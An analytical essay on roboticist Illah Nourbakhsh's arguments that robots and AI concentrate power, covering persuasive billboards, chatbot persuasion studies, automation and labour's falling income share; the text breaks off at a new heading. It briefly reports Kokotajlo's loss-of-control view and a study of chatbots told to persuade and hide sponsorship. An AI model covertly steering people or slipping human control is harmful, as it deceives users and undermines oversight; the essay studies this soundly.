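# Illah Nourbakhsh on robots, power and who controls autonomous technology

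## Who Nourbakhsh is and what he argues

Illah Nourbakhsh is an Iranian-born professor of robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In books and essays for general readers, beginning in 2013, he argued that robots and artificial intelligence can strengthen companies and other large institutions at the expense of ordinary people. He also builds robots, and he held that the same technology can strengthen ordinary people if communities choose what to use it for.

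Nourbakhsh earned his three degrees in computer science at Stanford and joined Carnegie Mellon in 1997. In 2004, on leave from the university, he led the robotics group at NASA's Ames Research Center while the agency was landing its rovers on Mars. His CREATE Lab (Community Robotics, Education and Technology Empowerment) at Carnegie Mellon takes no defence money and builds sensors, robots and data tools with schools and residents. Since 2021 he has also headed the university's Center for Shared Prosperity. He chairs Airviz, a home air quality company, which is relevant because pollution monitoring is one of his main examples.

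Official pages give him different titles. Carnegie Mellon University's page lists him as Kavcic-Moura Professor of Robotics, while pages from the World Economic Forum and CIC, an association of American colleges, list him as K&L Gates Professor of Ethics and Computational Technologies. Simon & Schuster's author page puts the K&L Gates chair in the past tense, so the Kavcic-Moura title is the current one. Carnegie Mellon's page also lists him as director of the lab at the top and co-director a few lines further down. Co-director is probably right, since Simon & Schuster also uses it.

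### What counts as a robot

Nourbakhsh uses the word "robot" for any system that senses the physical world, interprets what it senses and acts on the result. This is broader than most people's picture of a robot as a machine with a body. He comes close to stating this definition in *All Too Inhuman*, his 2015 essay for the journal Foreign Affairs, which describes technologies that "collect, interpret, and respond to massive amounts of real-world data". By this definition, robots include drones, billboards that change their advertisements after analyzing the faces in front of them, and phones that choose what to show based on the owner's location.

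Nourbakhsh deliberately counts a wide range of machines as robots. In a 2013 essay for HuffPost, he described the new robotics as the old factory kind combined with computer vision, machine dialogue, cloud computing, data mining and machine learning, all at prices that allow mass use. He wrote that this combination carries the Internet's winning strategies for marketing and moneymaking back into the physical world. If that is what matters about robots, the billboard and the drone belong together, since each brings into the street something that organisations had previously done only online. When Carnegie Mellon University announced his first general book that year, it reported that he called the result a "new species" that bridges the material and digital worlds.

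A definition this wide also covers automatic doors. Nourbakhsh partly fixed this in 2015 by separating robotic appliances from robotic agents. An appliance follows fixed directions, and he wanted its limits to be obvious. It should have no face or human-sounding speech, and a vacuum cleaner should not tell its owner that it missed him. An agent forms goals and makes decisions, and he wanted people to be able to ask it what it knows and intends. The distinction is sensible for designers, but it sorts machines by how much they decide. His political worry is mostly about who owns them, so a simple camera owned by a large firm could matter more than a clever robot in somebody's kitchen.

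### The books and the essay

*Robot Futures*, which MIT Press published in 2013, alternates short pieces of fiction with technical analysis. Each scene takes place further into the future than the last, and the analysis then explains which existing technology points that way. The contents page of *Robot Futures* lists five scenarios and a closing chapter, "Which robot future? A way forward". The first two scenarios, "New mediocracy" and "Robot smog", deal with machines that steer shoppers and voters and with robots that clutter public space. The other three move closer to the person:

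- "Dehumanizing robots" concerns social robots, machines that people talk to and live beside. Nourbakhsh proposes that habits formed with them will change how people treat one another. He also expected some people to bully robots.
- "Attention dilution disorder" follows telepresence, the use of a remote robot as a stand-in body, to the point where one person deals with people in several distant places at the same time.
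- "Brainspotting" imagines engineering at microscopic scale that makes the human body itself the best vessel for robots.

In the last chapter he proposes community robotics, in which residents decide what the machines are for. In 2013 he modestly said it "just might be an antidote".

A fictional scene can show that a future is imaginable, and the analysis beside it can show that engineers already have the parts to build it. When the fiction is good, readers can easily miss that this doesn't show anyone will build it or that the public would accept it. Nourbakhsh needs an argument about incentives and institutions to show those things, and he gives more of one in the Foreign Affairs essay.

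He starts there from a contrast with the factory robots of the late twentieth century. Those worked behind protective fences, at tasks wholly separate from human ones. The fences have now gone, and robots share spaces that only people used to occupy, while the people who design them have little training in ethics, privacy or human rights. In the HuffPost essay he had explained this gap by the history of the field. Pure mathematicians can do without ethics courses because their discoveries rarely have immediate social effects, whereas civil engineers cannot, because bridges fall down. Robotics, on his account, was about to move from the first situation to the second, and hardly any American degree programmes in it had caught up. (His example of how an abstract field can suddenly matter was a young mathematician who finds an algorithm that unlocks every encrypted password.)

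Nourbakhsh wrote *AI and Humanity* with Jennifer Keating. It came out in March 2020, though some library catalogues date it to 2019. Keating and Nourbakhsh (2020) borrow their method from literary and cultural studies. They examine keywords that people use about both machines and society, and read literary texts beside AI systems, to give readers a better vocabulary for what AI does to them. The chapter titles pair political words with personal ones: labour with "concepts of the self", inequality with "(post)humanity", and weaponry with agency and dehumanisation. Here and throughout Nourbakhsh's work, agency means a person's capacity to form their own aims and make informed choices that have some effect.

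His later publications are harder to use as evidence of what he now thinks about power. *Turn Left* (Nourbakhsh, 2025) is a memoir of his life between cultures, from the Iranian Revolution to AI, which he discussed at San Mateo Public Library in June 2025. *Crunch Time* (Nourbakhsh and Druckman, 2026), listed for publication on 27 October 2026, collects essays on careers and education by more than forty contributors. The publisher urges readers to "access their agency in the AI age". Agency is an old theme of his, but the publisher's description doesn't mention corporate power, and a blurb is weak evidence of his views either way.

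New Books in Technology's interview *Robot Futures* (2023) is dated August 2023 but is probably much older. The biography in its notes leaves out *AI and Humanity* and matches, word for word, the one that MIT Press attached to an interview from March 2013. His developed arguments about power therefore date from 2013 to 2020, and he may have changed his mind since.

### The argument, step by step

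He never set the argument out as a numbered list. Put together from the 2013 and 2015 texts, it runs roughly like this:

1. Robots gather data about people in physical space and act on it, continuously and at a scale no human staff could match.
2. Large institutions are best placed to exploit this. They can pay for the research, and in 2015 he noted that much of it happens in secretive corporate projects that regulators can barely see.
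3. When a machine does harm, responsibility becomes harder to trace.
4. People therefore lose information and choice, and the institutions gain power over them.

His example of the third step is a robot that lives with its owner and learns from the household. After some years its behaviour comes partly from the original program and partly from its "upbringing", and then it injures someone. He wrote in 2015 that blame would be hard to divide between owner and maker under existing liability law. He expected the gap between what robots can do and what regulation covers to widen every year.

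The fourth step rests on a claim about political theory. In Nourbakhsh's account, democracy and capitalism both assume that if informed people act rationally and freely, their separate choices add up to a good outcome for society. Both systems therefore need people to have information and the power to choose. He argued that collecting data on human behaviour at the scale robots do threatens both conditions, because the collector learns how to influence the people the data came from, often without their knowledge.

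The second step seems the weakest. Nourbakhsh stressed in 2013 that the new robotics is affordable, and his chapter on robot smog depends on hobbyists having plenty of it. If anyone can buy the hardware, its price cannot be what favours large institutions, so their advantage would have to come from the data. A company with ten thousand cameras can compare and test in ways that the owner of one camera cannot, and the gap grows with each camera. This version is plausible and fits his examples better, but it makes the argument depend on whether institutions are allowed to pool what they collect, which laws can change.

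A legislature can also assign responsibility by making the manufacturer or the owner pay for an injury regardless of its cause, much as many countries already do for defective products. Nobody would then have to work out why the robot acted as it did. The rule would leave that unexplained, but it would keep the victim from bearing the cost, which is a good part of what accountability is for.

His 2015 remedies also don't quite fit his diagnosis. He asked for ethics training for engineers, a clear line between appliances and agents, and machines that people can question. He discussed institutions only in general terms, saying governments should "design institutions and processes" to integrate artificial agents into society. But engineers trained in ethics still work for whoever owns the robots. Community robotics, the remedy in his 2013 book, addresses the ownership problem more directly.

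### Power and identity

Nourbakhsh did not present these arguments as a theory of power. He never ranked power as the main risk in the 2013 and 2015 essays, and the danger he put near the top of the Foreign Affairs essay was a "collective identity crisis over what it means to be human".

Nourbakhsh's worry about identity is that how people treat machines and how they treat other people will affect each other, whether or not any corporation gains from it. People will deal every day with delivery machines, taxis and drones that sometimes run themselves and sometimes have a remote human operator. They will not know which, so they will not be able to keep separate manners for machines and people.

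Nourbakhsh predicted in 2015 that robotic legs would probably replace wheelchairs within two decades, which would clearly benefit the more than 65 million people who, by his count, used one. But he expected healthy people to want such devices too, and later to want implants that made them better at mathematics or music. What it means to be human would then depend on who could pay, and he thought today's arguments about inequality would come to "seem almost quaint".

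Power is more prominent in some of his talks. Nourbakhsh's undated slides *AI, Humanity & Education* include one headed "Digital Labor" with only the word "Power" beneath it. An earlier slide quotes a museum text on Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which raised the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day from one pound to fifty. Picking then became the bottleneck, and slaveowners forced enslaved people to work longer and harder. The gin saved labour at one stage but made life worse for the people at the stage before it, because of who owned the property and the people. Although this example doesn't involve robots, it sums up his general view.

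### Distant takeover and loss of control

By 2013 much had been written about the singularity, the point at which computer systems begin to invent technologies beyond those of their human creators. Some writers expected paradise and others enslavement. In the HuffPost essay, Nourbakhsh wrote that he found "this talk of a far future hurtful to our near future", though he did not say that such outcomes were impossible. He expected the next few decades to bring "mediocre robots with questionable intentions", and he thought society would get them wrong for many years before it had a hope of getting them right. He made the same point in 2015, when he wrote of "small train wrecks" that long-range visions can hide from view.

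This claim assumes that worrying about one thing makes people neglect the other, and he offered no evidence for that. It also depends on the word "mediocre", which he did not quite stick to. In the 2015 essay he wrote that no fundamental barrier would keep robots out of the labour market and that nearly every job would be at risk. Robots that can do nearly every job are not mediocre. The leading AI models of 2026 are not mediocre either, though current robots may be.

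The best reply to Nourbakhsh is that loss of control may not be as distant as he assumes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, gave a version of this reply in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. If developers build a handful of systems far more capable than any person, he argued, those systems would end up running the robot armies and deciding what information people see, and through that would shape everything else. A great deal therefore depends on what the systems value, and, as Rodriguez put it, nobody yet knows how to specify that. There may be only a few years left to find out. If this timetable is roughly right, loss of control is a near-term problem and Nourbakhsh can't set it aside as distant, though his reason keeps much of its force if the timetable is several decades too early.

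Nourbakhsh and Kokotajlo differ mainly on whether the machine does what its owner wants. Nourbakhsh describes a machine that does, so the trouble lies with the owner, while Kokotajlo describes a powerful machine that does not reliably do what anyone wants. Both cannot be true of the same machine at the same moment, but the first situation can easily lead to the second if an institution gains power by handing decisions to its systems and later finds that it cannot take them back.

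*The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, an essay by Danielle Allen and Glen Weyl, treats "collapse and singularity" as twin threats to democracy. They trace part of the danger to the cost of building the largest models and the race to build them, which can concentrate power in public or private hands that no electorate controls. On that view, Nourbakhsh and Kokotajlo would both dislike the race, but for different reasons.

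Some of the remedies also overlap. The 2015 demand that people be able to ask a machine what it knows and what it wants is close to what anyone worried about control would ask for. One of the undated slides is headed "Pick One: Performance, Predictability", which suggests, though it is only a heading, that he too saw capable machines as hard to predict.

The main conflict is over who should hold the technology. A person who fears loss of control has some reason to want few developers, closely supervised, because each additional one could make a mistake nobody can undo. Someone worried about large institutions has reason to want the opposite. Nourbakhsh's 2013 and 2015 essays do not address that choice, and he had little need to address it because he had mediocre robots in mind.

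## Machines that study and steer people

Nourbakhsh's most detailed example of a mediocre robot with questionable intentions is an advertising billboard. He described it in *All Too Inhuman*, where he expected it "in the coming years", and it works in a loop:

1. A camera follows the pupils of people several metres away and records what they look at. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere were already developing this in 2015.
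2. Software estimates each person's age and sex and reads mood from the face.
3. The billboard tries out a message, and the system records how people react and what they go on to buy.
4. The owner pools the results into a long history of how each advertisement works on each type of customer.
5. The billboard draws on that history to pick its next message.

None of this requires much intelligence. The system can misread many faces and still learn which message sells, if enough people walk past. Parts of the loop existed by about 2016, when HuffPost reported that Clear Channel Outdoor was introducing billboards in the United States that collected data from passing phones. The company could work out the average age and sex of a billboard's audience and whether those people later visited a shop.

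In *A Robot Invasion Is Near*, a set of predictions for The Wall Street Journal, Nourbakhsh (2014) told a similar story from the customer's side. In 2035 a house-hunter tours an apartment with a robot estate agent, which projects the house-hunter's own furniture into the rooms and adds some retro table lamps. The lamps seem familiar. The house-hunter glanced at them in a digital shop window a week earlier, the advertisement must have tracked this, and they have been turning up everywhere since. The house-hunter turns down the apartment but buys the lamp.

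It's not obvious what has gone wrong here. The house-hunter may have liked the lamp from the first glance, in which case the system found an existing wish and saved a shopping trip, or a week of seeing lamps may have created the wish. Nourbakhsh needs something like the second case for his argument about power, but the scene fits either, and the house-hunter couldn't tell which it was. The critic Rob Horning had already raised a related, more general worry in *Bot Like Me* (2013), a review of *Robot Futures*. His concern was that people are often ambivalent, but machines turn people's behaviour into a fixed profile and then rearrange their surroundings to match it. A glance at a lamp may express curiosity or even distaste, but after a week of lamps the person may come to want one and so match the profile.

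### From the shopper to the voter

Nourbakhsh extended this from shoppers to voters under the name "new mediocracy". In his 2013 HuffPost essay he wrote that data mining and computer vision would "eventually remote-control the shopper, consumer and voter". In the later HuffPost interview, after a panel at MIT, he asked what it would mean for the winner of an election to be whoever "has the best machine learning". He expected the richest groups to get the tools first, perhaps in little more than two election cycles. A campaign would learn from a voter's past behaviour which messages work and surround the voter with them. He thought this could leave people less informed, because they would stop seeing "the whole landscape".

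Moving from steering shoppers to steering voters is harder than Nourbakhsh made it sound. A shop's best data is its record of whether the customer bought the lamp, but a secret ballot prevents a campaign from recording how anybody voted. The campaign has to learn from indirect evidence such as clicks, donations and polls.

In his 2015 essay, Nourbakhsh ties the threat to a change in how companies make money. Customers used to pay for goods directly. Online, they increasingly get services that seem free, while the company earns its income by recording what they do and selling what it learns, often without their knowledge. His example was Google, which analysed search histories and e-mails to sell targeted advertising space. Robots would extend this practice to the street, where people cannot escape it by closing a browser tab.

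The owner of the data can decide what each person sees and pick each message for its known effect on similar people. Nourbakhsh thinks this weakens the two things that democracy and markets both need, informed people and real choices.

But influence alone can't be the harm, because shops and campaigns have always tried to influence people, and a well-aimed message can be true and useful. Nourbakhsh's argument also depends on concealment or a large imbalance between the two sides. He described such an imbalance in *Google's Android Dreams* (2013), a New Yorker essay that a blog reposted as *Google's Robot Army* (2013), where he complained of a lack of "information parity" between people and robots. An Amazon drone would have access to a passer-by's name, address and shopping habits, while the passer-by would know almost nothing about the drone.

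He also assumes more than he needs to when he says that free and informed choices add up to the best outcome for society. Someone who values elections mainly because they let people remove a government peacefully can accept that voters are often badly informed, but should still worry if the government owns the best machine for steering them.

CBS News' *CMU Robotics Professor Warns Of Growing Technology* reports a radio interview from after the book came out, in which Nourbakhsh described everyday behaviour as digital labour. Companies collect data on what people listen to, how they drive and where they look, then process and resell it. The glance at the lamp would count as this kind of labour. When a listener taps the heart on the music service Pandora, he said, Pandora becomes more valuable and its chief executive makes money, while the listener gets no benefit.

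The last part goes too far. Pandora's listeners got music that suited them, and Nourbakhsh himself wrote in 2014 that people would trade their behaviour for "simple conveniences". His complaint is stronger as one about a bad bargain, in which people don't know what they are selling or how much it sells for. A single tap is also worth almost nothing until it is pooled with millions of others, so listeners would probably do better to bargain as a group than to wait for individual payments.

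### Does knowing people give power over them?

All of this assumes that knowing more about a person gives power over that person's choices. Researchers can partly test this assumption with language models, the systems behind chatbots, by giving a model personal information about some people but not others.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent's side were 81% higher than when they debated a human without them. Human debaters who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

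The 81% figure compares a machine that has the facts with a person who lacks them, so it mixes the effect of the facts with the difference between machine and person. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts is a better test of Nourbakhsh's premise. The paper originally reported that the facts gave GPT-4 a significant advantage, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. They now estimate that the facts raised the odds by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%. The experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from personal information from no benefit.

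Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers personalised conversations in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with personal data, and trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Conversations without personalisation moved opinion by 8.5 points on average. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

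So knowing the person increased the effect by only about a twentieth. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence did more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. In another method, which resembles the billboard, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model to predict which reply would shift opinion, then had it choose among at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones.

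These results suggest that the billboard would gain more from data pooled across many people than from data about the person in front of it. A company may not need to know much about the person looking at the lamp if it has learned from a million other people which lamp advertisement works. Guarding your own data would then give you little protection, since other people's data would work nearly as well. This supports the version of Nourbakhsh's argument in which institutions gain their advantage by pooling what they collect. That advantage may not last, because the same method made a small open model about as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024, and such models can run on a laptop.

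The model's claims were also less accurate when it made more of them. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This fits poorly with Nourbakhsh's picture of a steered voter who sees too little, because a voter could hear a great deal and still end up badly informed.

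It is too early to dismiss personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on it as conflicting, and suggests that richer traits such as personality or moral outlook may matter more than demographics. The British experiments also didn't test a machine that, like the billboard, watches the body.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer. In the experiment, 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that, in some conversations, secretly received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. Participants rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole experiment, including conversations after the researchers disclosed the sensing, people moved toward the chatbot's view in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without.

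That is a big difference, but the study was very small. When the researchers removed the signals, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, so the instruction may explain part of the effect. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, and it may simply have sounded more confident. Someone should repeat the experiment with false signals and many more people.

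These effects fall short of control over people's views. The largest study found shifts of several points on a 100-point scale, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the strongest effects came from long, dense discussions, which people may not choose to have outside a survey. Still, a shift of a few points could decide a close election if a campaign could reach enough voters this way, and that possibility is enough to support Nourbakhsh's worry about the best machine learning.

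### Machines that can be questioned

The robot estate agent in the lamp scene talks, so it is probably more persuasive than the billboard. In the British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model. Control of the robot also changes during the tour. It greets the house-hunter, and then the apartment's owners speak through it from Florida.

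Nourbakhsh uses the term adjustable autonomy for a design like this, in which the robot can switch between running itself and being run by a human operator out of sight. Horning quotes his warning in *Robot Futures* that such controls "act as a veil" over whom people are dealing with. People judge a recommendation partly by who makes it, so it matters that the house-hunter can't know whether praise for the lamps would come from the owners, who might actually like them, or from a sales program. Nourbakhsh adds that product placement probably pays for the owners' connection. Horning points out that operators can also use the veil to avoid responsibility for what a machine does by handing control to it, which matters more when the machine is a weapon.

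Nourbakhsh's 2015 remedy was that appliances should not imitate people and that robots claiming agency should answer questions about their knowledge and goals. He reasoned that people usually decide who is accountable by finding out what somebody intended. Under his rule, the house-hunter could ask why the lamps were there, and the robot would have to mention the glance and the sponsor.

The rule would do less about the billboard. It has no face and doesn't pretend to be anyone, so it already meets the standard for appliances, even though it makes decisions about people all day. It is also doubtful that learning about a sales motive protects people much. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book through either a search page or a chatbot, after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored.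 The results depended mostly on what the researchers told the chatbot to do:

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page listing them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

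The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% is small enough to be due to chance. When the chatbot hid its purpose, fewer than one reader in ten could identify the promoted books. Readers in every group were about equally willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, so most were presumably as content as the buyer of the lamp. Their contentment doesn't show that they chose freely, since the researchers picked the sponsored books at random and most readers who used the persuading chatbot still chose one.

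A label is weaker than an honest answer to a direct question, and Salvi and colleagues did not test a chatbot that had to answer such questions honestly. But a company that can tell its chatbot to hide a sales motive can also tell it to lie when a customer asks about it, so Nourbakhsh's rule would need someone outside the company to check the answers. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of a chatbot's instructions, or a legal separation between recommending products and selling them. Both seem more promising than relying on the customer to ask.

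### Robot smog and the conflicting futures

After a chapter on advertising, in which the robots work for companies, *Robot Futures* turns to robots that belong to hobbyists. *When DIY Robots Invade*, an extract adapted from this later chapter, begins with Rufus Terrill, a former marine who owned a pub in Atlanta. Terrill built a robot called BumBot from an electric scooter and a meat smoker, and gave it a water cannon to drive away people who loitered near the pub. Nourbakhsh expected cheap parts to produce "millions of Terrills", each with a different moral compass. He called the result robot smog and compared it to the garish amateur websites of the late 1990s, but thought it would be harder to avoid because a neighbour's robot might turn up in the vegetable garden.

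Horning objected that the two chapters conflict, since either corporate machines will determine what people think or people will be hacking robots for their own anarchic purposes. He said Nourbakhsh never considers how one future would affect the other. Horning thought an account that connected them would have shown robots spreading unevenly, along existing hierarchies. He also read the smog chapter as a case for paternalistic scientists building robots for communities so that individuals didn't build their own.

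Nourbakhsh's use of the term soon changed. In *Google's Android Dreams*, from December 2013, robot smog includes BumBot, joggers' drones and sign-spinning mannequins outside shops in Los Angeles. The essay ends with robots closing in on a pedestrian to deliver a new smartphone. The pedestrian's current phone rings, and answering it counts as accepting new terms of service. *See Robots Labor, Breathe Robot Smog* (2014), another article in his voice, compares the smog to spam that escapes from the screen and grows wheels. By July 2014 he was describing robot smog as what people would suffer "when every marketing bot wants your attention all the time", and his description no longer included hobbyists.

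This only partly answers Horning. It puts companies behind both the steering and the crowding, which removes one contradiction, but it drops the hobbyists without explanation. The 2014 article also ends by predicting that by 2035 communities will have as much power as corporations and governments to collect and use data. It then asks whether robots will bring "massive inequality or revolutionary empowerment", so Horning's question about who will own the robots was still open.

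The two futures are probably more compatible than Horning allowed. The web has had amateur pages and targeted advertising for decades, and large companies earn money by placing ads beside the amateurs' work. BumBot was already partly commercial, since Terrill wanted an entrance that customers would walk through. If robots develop as the web did, hobbyists will build many of the machines in the park while a few companies run the software and keep the data. Nourbakhsh didn't describe that combination in these texts, though it would have reconciled his two chapters.

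## Robots that replace paid work

Nourbakhsh's argument about work needs fewer assumptions than his argument about persuasion, because a robot can take a job without changing anybody's mind. He made the argument about work in an essay for MIT Technology Review. Siegel (2013) posted an extract in May of that year under its title, *It's time to talk about the burgeoning robot middle class*, and Quartz published a longer text.

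He began with a chart from *Race Against the Machine*, a book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT. It follows American productivity, output, employment and household income from 1953 to 2011. All four rose together until the 1980s, when median household income levelled off. About a decade later employment flattened too, while productivity and output kept climbing. Nourbakhsh concluded that companies could get richer without their employees benefiting, and he expected robots to make this worse in three ways:

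- A robot can be worse than the person it replaces but cheaper. His example is the supermarket self-checkout, which is slower than a clerk and makes more mistakes.
- A robot can be better than the person. He thought this was only a matter of time for whole categories of jobs, and that workers would have to retrain again and again as machines caught up with each new skill.
- One person can supervise many robots from a distance. The robots do the routine work and call for help with hard decisions, so a few supervisors and a lot of unintelligent machines could replace a whole factory of people.

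Self-checkout is the case that most clearly involves power. When a robot does a job better than the worker it replaces, customers benefit, and some of that gain could in principle compensate the worker. Self-checkout does the job worse, so the clerk loses a wage and the shopper gets poorer service. Only the company gains, and it can go ahead because neither the clerk nor the shopper has a say. The shopper also scans the groceries without pay, which is more literally unpaid work than digital labour is.

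Nourbakhsh left out prices. A shopper who hates the machine can go elsewhere, or may put up with it because the groceries are cheaper, as people do with budget airlines. The clerk loses the job whatever happens to prices, but his argument about customers works only if shops keep the savings or all install the machines at once.

### The Baxter calculation

His other example of a robot that is merely good enough was Baxter, a two-armed factory robot from the Boston company Rethink Robotics. It cost $20,000, and he wrote that a company replacing one employee with it would recover the money within the year. He didn't show his calculation, but made-up figures can illustrate it. If a worker earns $30,000 a year, and Baxter can do 80% of the work and costs $2,000 a year to run, it does $24,000 worth of work a year. The company saves $22,000 a year after running costs, so Baxter pays for itself in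 about 11 months.

The result depends heavily on what happens to the work that Baxter can't do, and on how often somebody has to fix it:

| Assumption | Yearly saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter does 80%, and the company pays someone for the rest | $22,000 | 11 months |
| Baxter does 80%, and the company pays nobody for the rest | $28,000 | 9 months |
| Baxter does 80%, but fixing it takes a quarter of a worker's time | $14,500 | 17 months |
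| Baxter does half, and fixing it takes a quarter of a worker's time | $5,500 | 44 months |

In the second row, the company does best by leaving a fifth of the job to colleagues or customers, which is what Nourbakhsh worried about. Baxter's buyers seem to have had results closer to those near the bottom of the table.

*Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, a history from the American engineering society ASME, blames the company's fall on its decision to put springs in the robot's joints. The springs softened collisions with people and allowed Rethink to use cheap motors and gearboxes, but they also made the arms imprecise, and the company could not remove them without starting again. Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters in 2015 to load and unload its machines. The robots missed their target positions, and staff spent so long troubleshooting that the firm doubted it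 was getting a good return. It sold both robots when orders for the part they handled fell.

Rethink closed in October 2018, after raising about $150 million. Demaitre (2025) reported in *Rethink Robotics shuts down — again* that a German group relaunched the company in 2024 with different robots, and that it soon failed again. Meanwhile, the Danish firm Universal Robots had taken over the market with precise robotic arms that started at about $50,000.

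So manufacturers paid more than twice as much for a robot that worked. This limits Nourbakhsh's point about mediocre robots but doesn't refute it. A factory that buys a clumsy robot loses parts and working hours to its mistakes, while a supermarket can leave many of the mistakes for its shoppers to deal with. Bad robots should therefore spread mainly where the buyer can make somebody else put up with them, so Baxter, a factory robot, was the wrong example.

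### From labour to capital

In his 2014 predictions for The Wall Street Journal, Nourbakhsh turned from jobs to income. Economists divide a country's income into labour income, which is mostly pay and benefits, and capital income, such as profits, dividends and rent. He drew on the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that Americans' capital income was even more unequal than their labour income. When a robot replaces a worker, he argued, the worker's wage goes to the robot's owner instead. Robotics is therefore an "accelerating pump from labor to capital", accelerating because robots get cheaper and better every year.

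He expected that by 2035 this would produce a robot-ownership gap, a difference in wealth between people who own robots and people who live on wages. He thought this gap would be far larger than the inequality that already existed between well-paid and badly paid workers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the richest tenth of people receive 30% of all wages and 70% of all capital income. If labour's share of total income is 60%, they get 18% of the total from wages and 28% from capital, or 46% altogether. If labour's share falls to 50%, they get 15% from wages and 35% from capital, or 50% altogether.

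Everyone else's share of total income falls from 54% to 50%. They would have as much money as before if total income grew by 8% in the meantime, so income could keep shifting to the owners for years without making most people poorer. But most people would lose ground relative to the owners, along with any influence that depends on their relative position. A ten-point fall in labour's share is a very big change, yet in this example it moves only four points of total income. For the gap to dwarf today's inequality by 2035, the owners would probably have to reinvest their gains and let them compound.

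The pump also works only if owners can keep what they save. If any factory can buy the same cheap robot, competitors will buy one too, and prices should fall until customers get most of the benefit. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman summarises a similar argument about wages in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*. Herbert Simon reasoned in 1965 that companies can always build more machines but can't easily find more people, so at full employment new technology should raise the pay of labour, the scarcer of the two. Freeman grants that this fits history, since real wages rose over the long run while the return on capital stayed roughly flat. But Simon treated all workers as alike and ignored who owns the machines. His reasoning also weakens as robots improve, because people are no longer scarce if a machine can do the same work.

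### The 2035 forecast and the figures for 2026

With nine years to go, labour's share of American income has fallen, as Nourbakhsh said it would. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the official figure in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, compares this with 63.9% at the start of 2000, in records that go back to 1947. On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

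The distribution of wealth also fits his forecast. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) covers a November speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to the bank's latest survey, the wealthiest tenth of households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half hold about 2%. Barr also cited research finding that business ownership has helped widen the gap over decades.

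Nourbakhsh's 2013 forecast of chronic underemployment has held up less well so far. In February, Barr (2026) said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that unemployment was close to its normal long-run level. Employers had created almost no new jobs over the previous year, but the labour force had barely grown either, so the lack of new jobs needn't mean that robots were replacing workers. Crosby still described unemployment as relatively low in September. However, a clerk who loses a good job and takes a worse one counts as employed, so a low unemployment rate doesn't rule out the kind of decline Nourbakhsh had in mind.

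None of this shows that robots caused the fall in labour's share, and the timing fits that explanation poorly. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the official series, which has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. Much of the fall since 2000 therefore came before Nourbakhsh made his forecast and before Baxter went on sale. However, Barr said that the decline sped up after the pandemic and was especially steep in the past year. AI could explain that, but so could other causes.

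Researchers favour three explanations for the fall in labour's share of income, according to Barr. These are technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer and larger companies, and weaker bargaining power for workers. Changes in how statisticians classify income account for part of the fall. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), an American think tank, argues that employers' excessive power is the root cause and that blaming AI distracts from it. This somewhat resembles Nourbakhsh's self-checkout example, where the problem is also that the company alone decides. But if the institute is right, labour's share could keep falling even without robots, and stronger unions could raise it again even if companies kept the robots they have.

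There is little direct evidence of replacement. In the same speech, as Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026), Barr said AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and that there was even evidence of it adding jobs. But he saw signs that it was replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones, in some sectors. National totals can't show whether robots or AI caused the fall in labour's share. That would require evidence that the share fell further in firms that adopted them than in similar firms that didn't.

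### Wolf's productivity test

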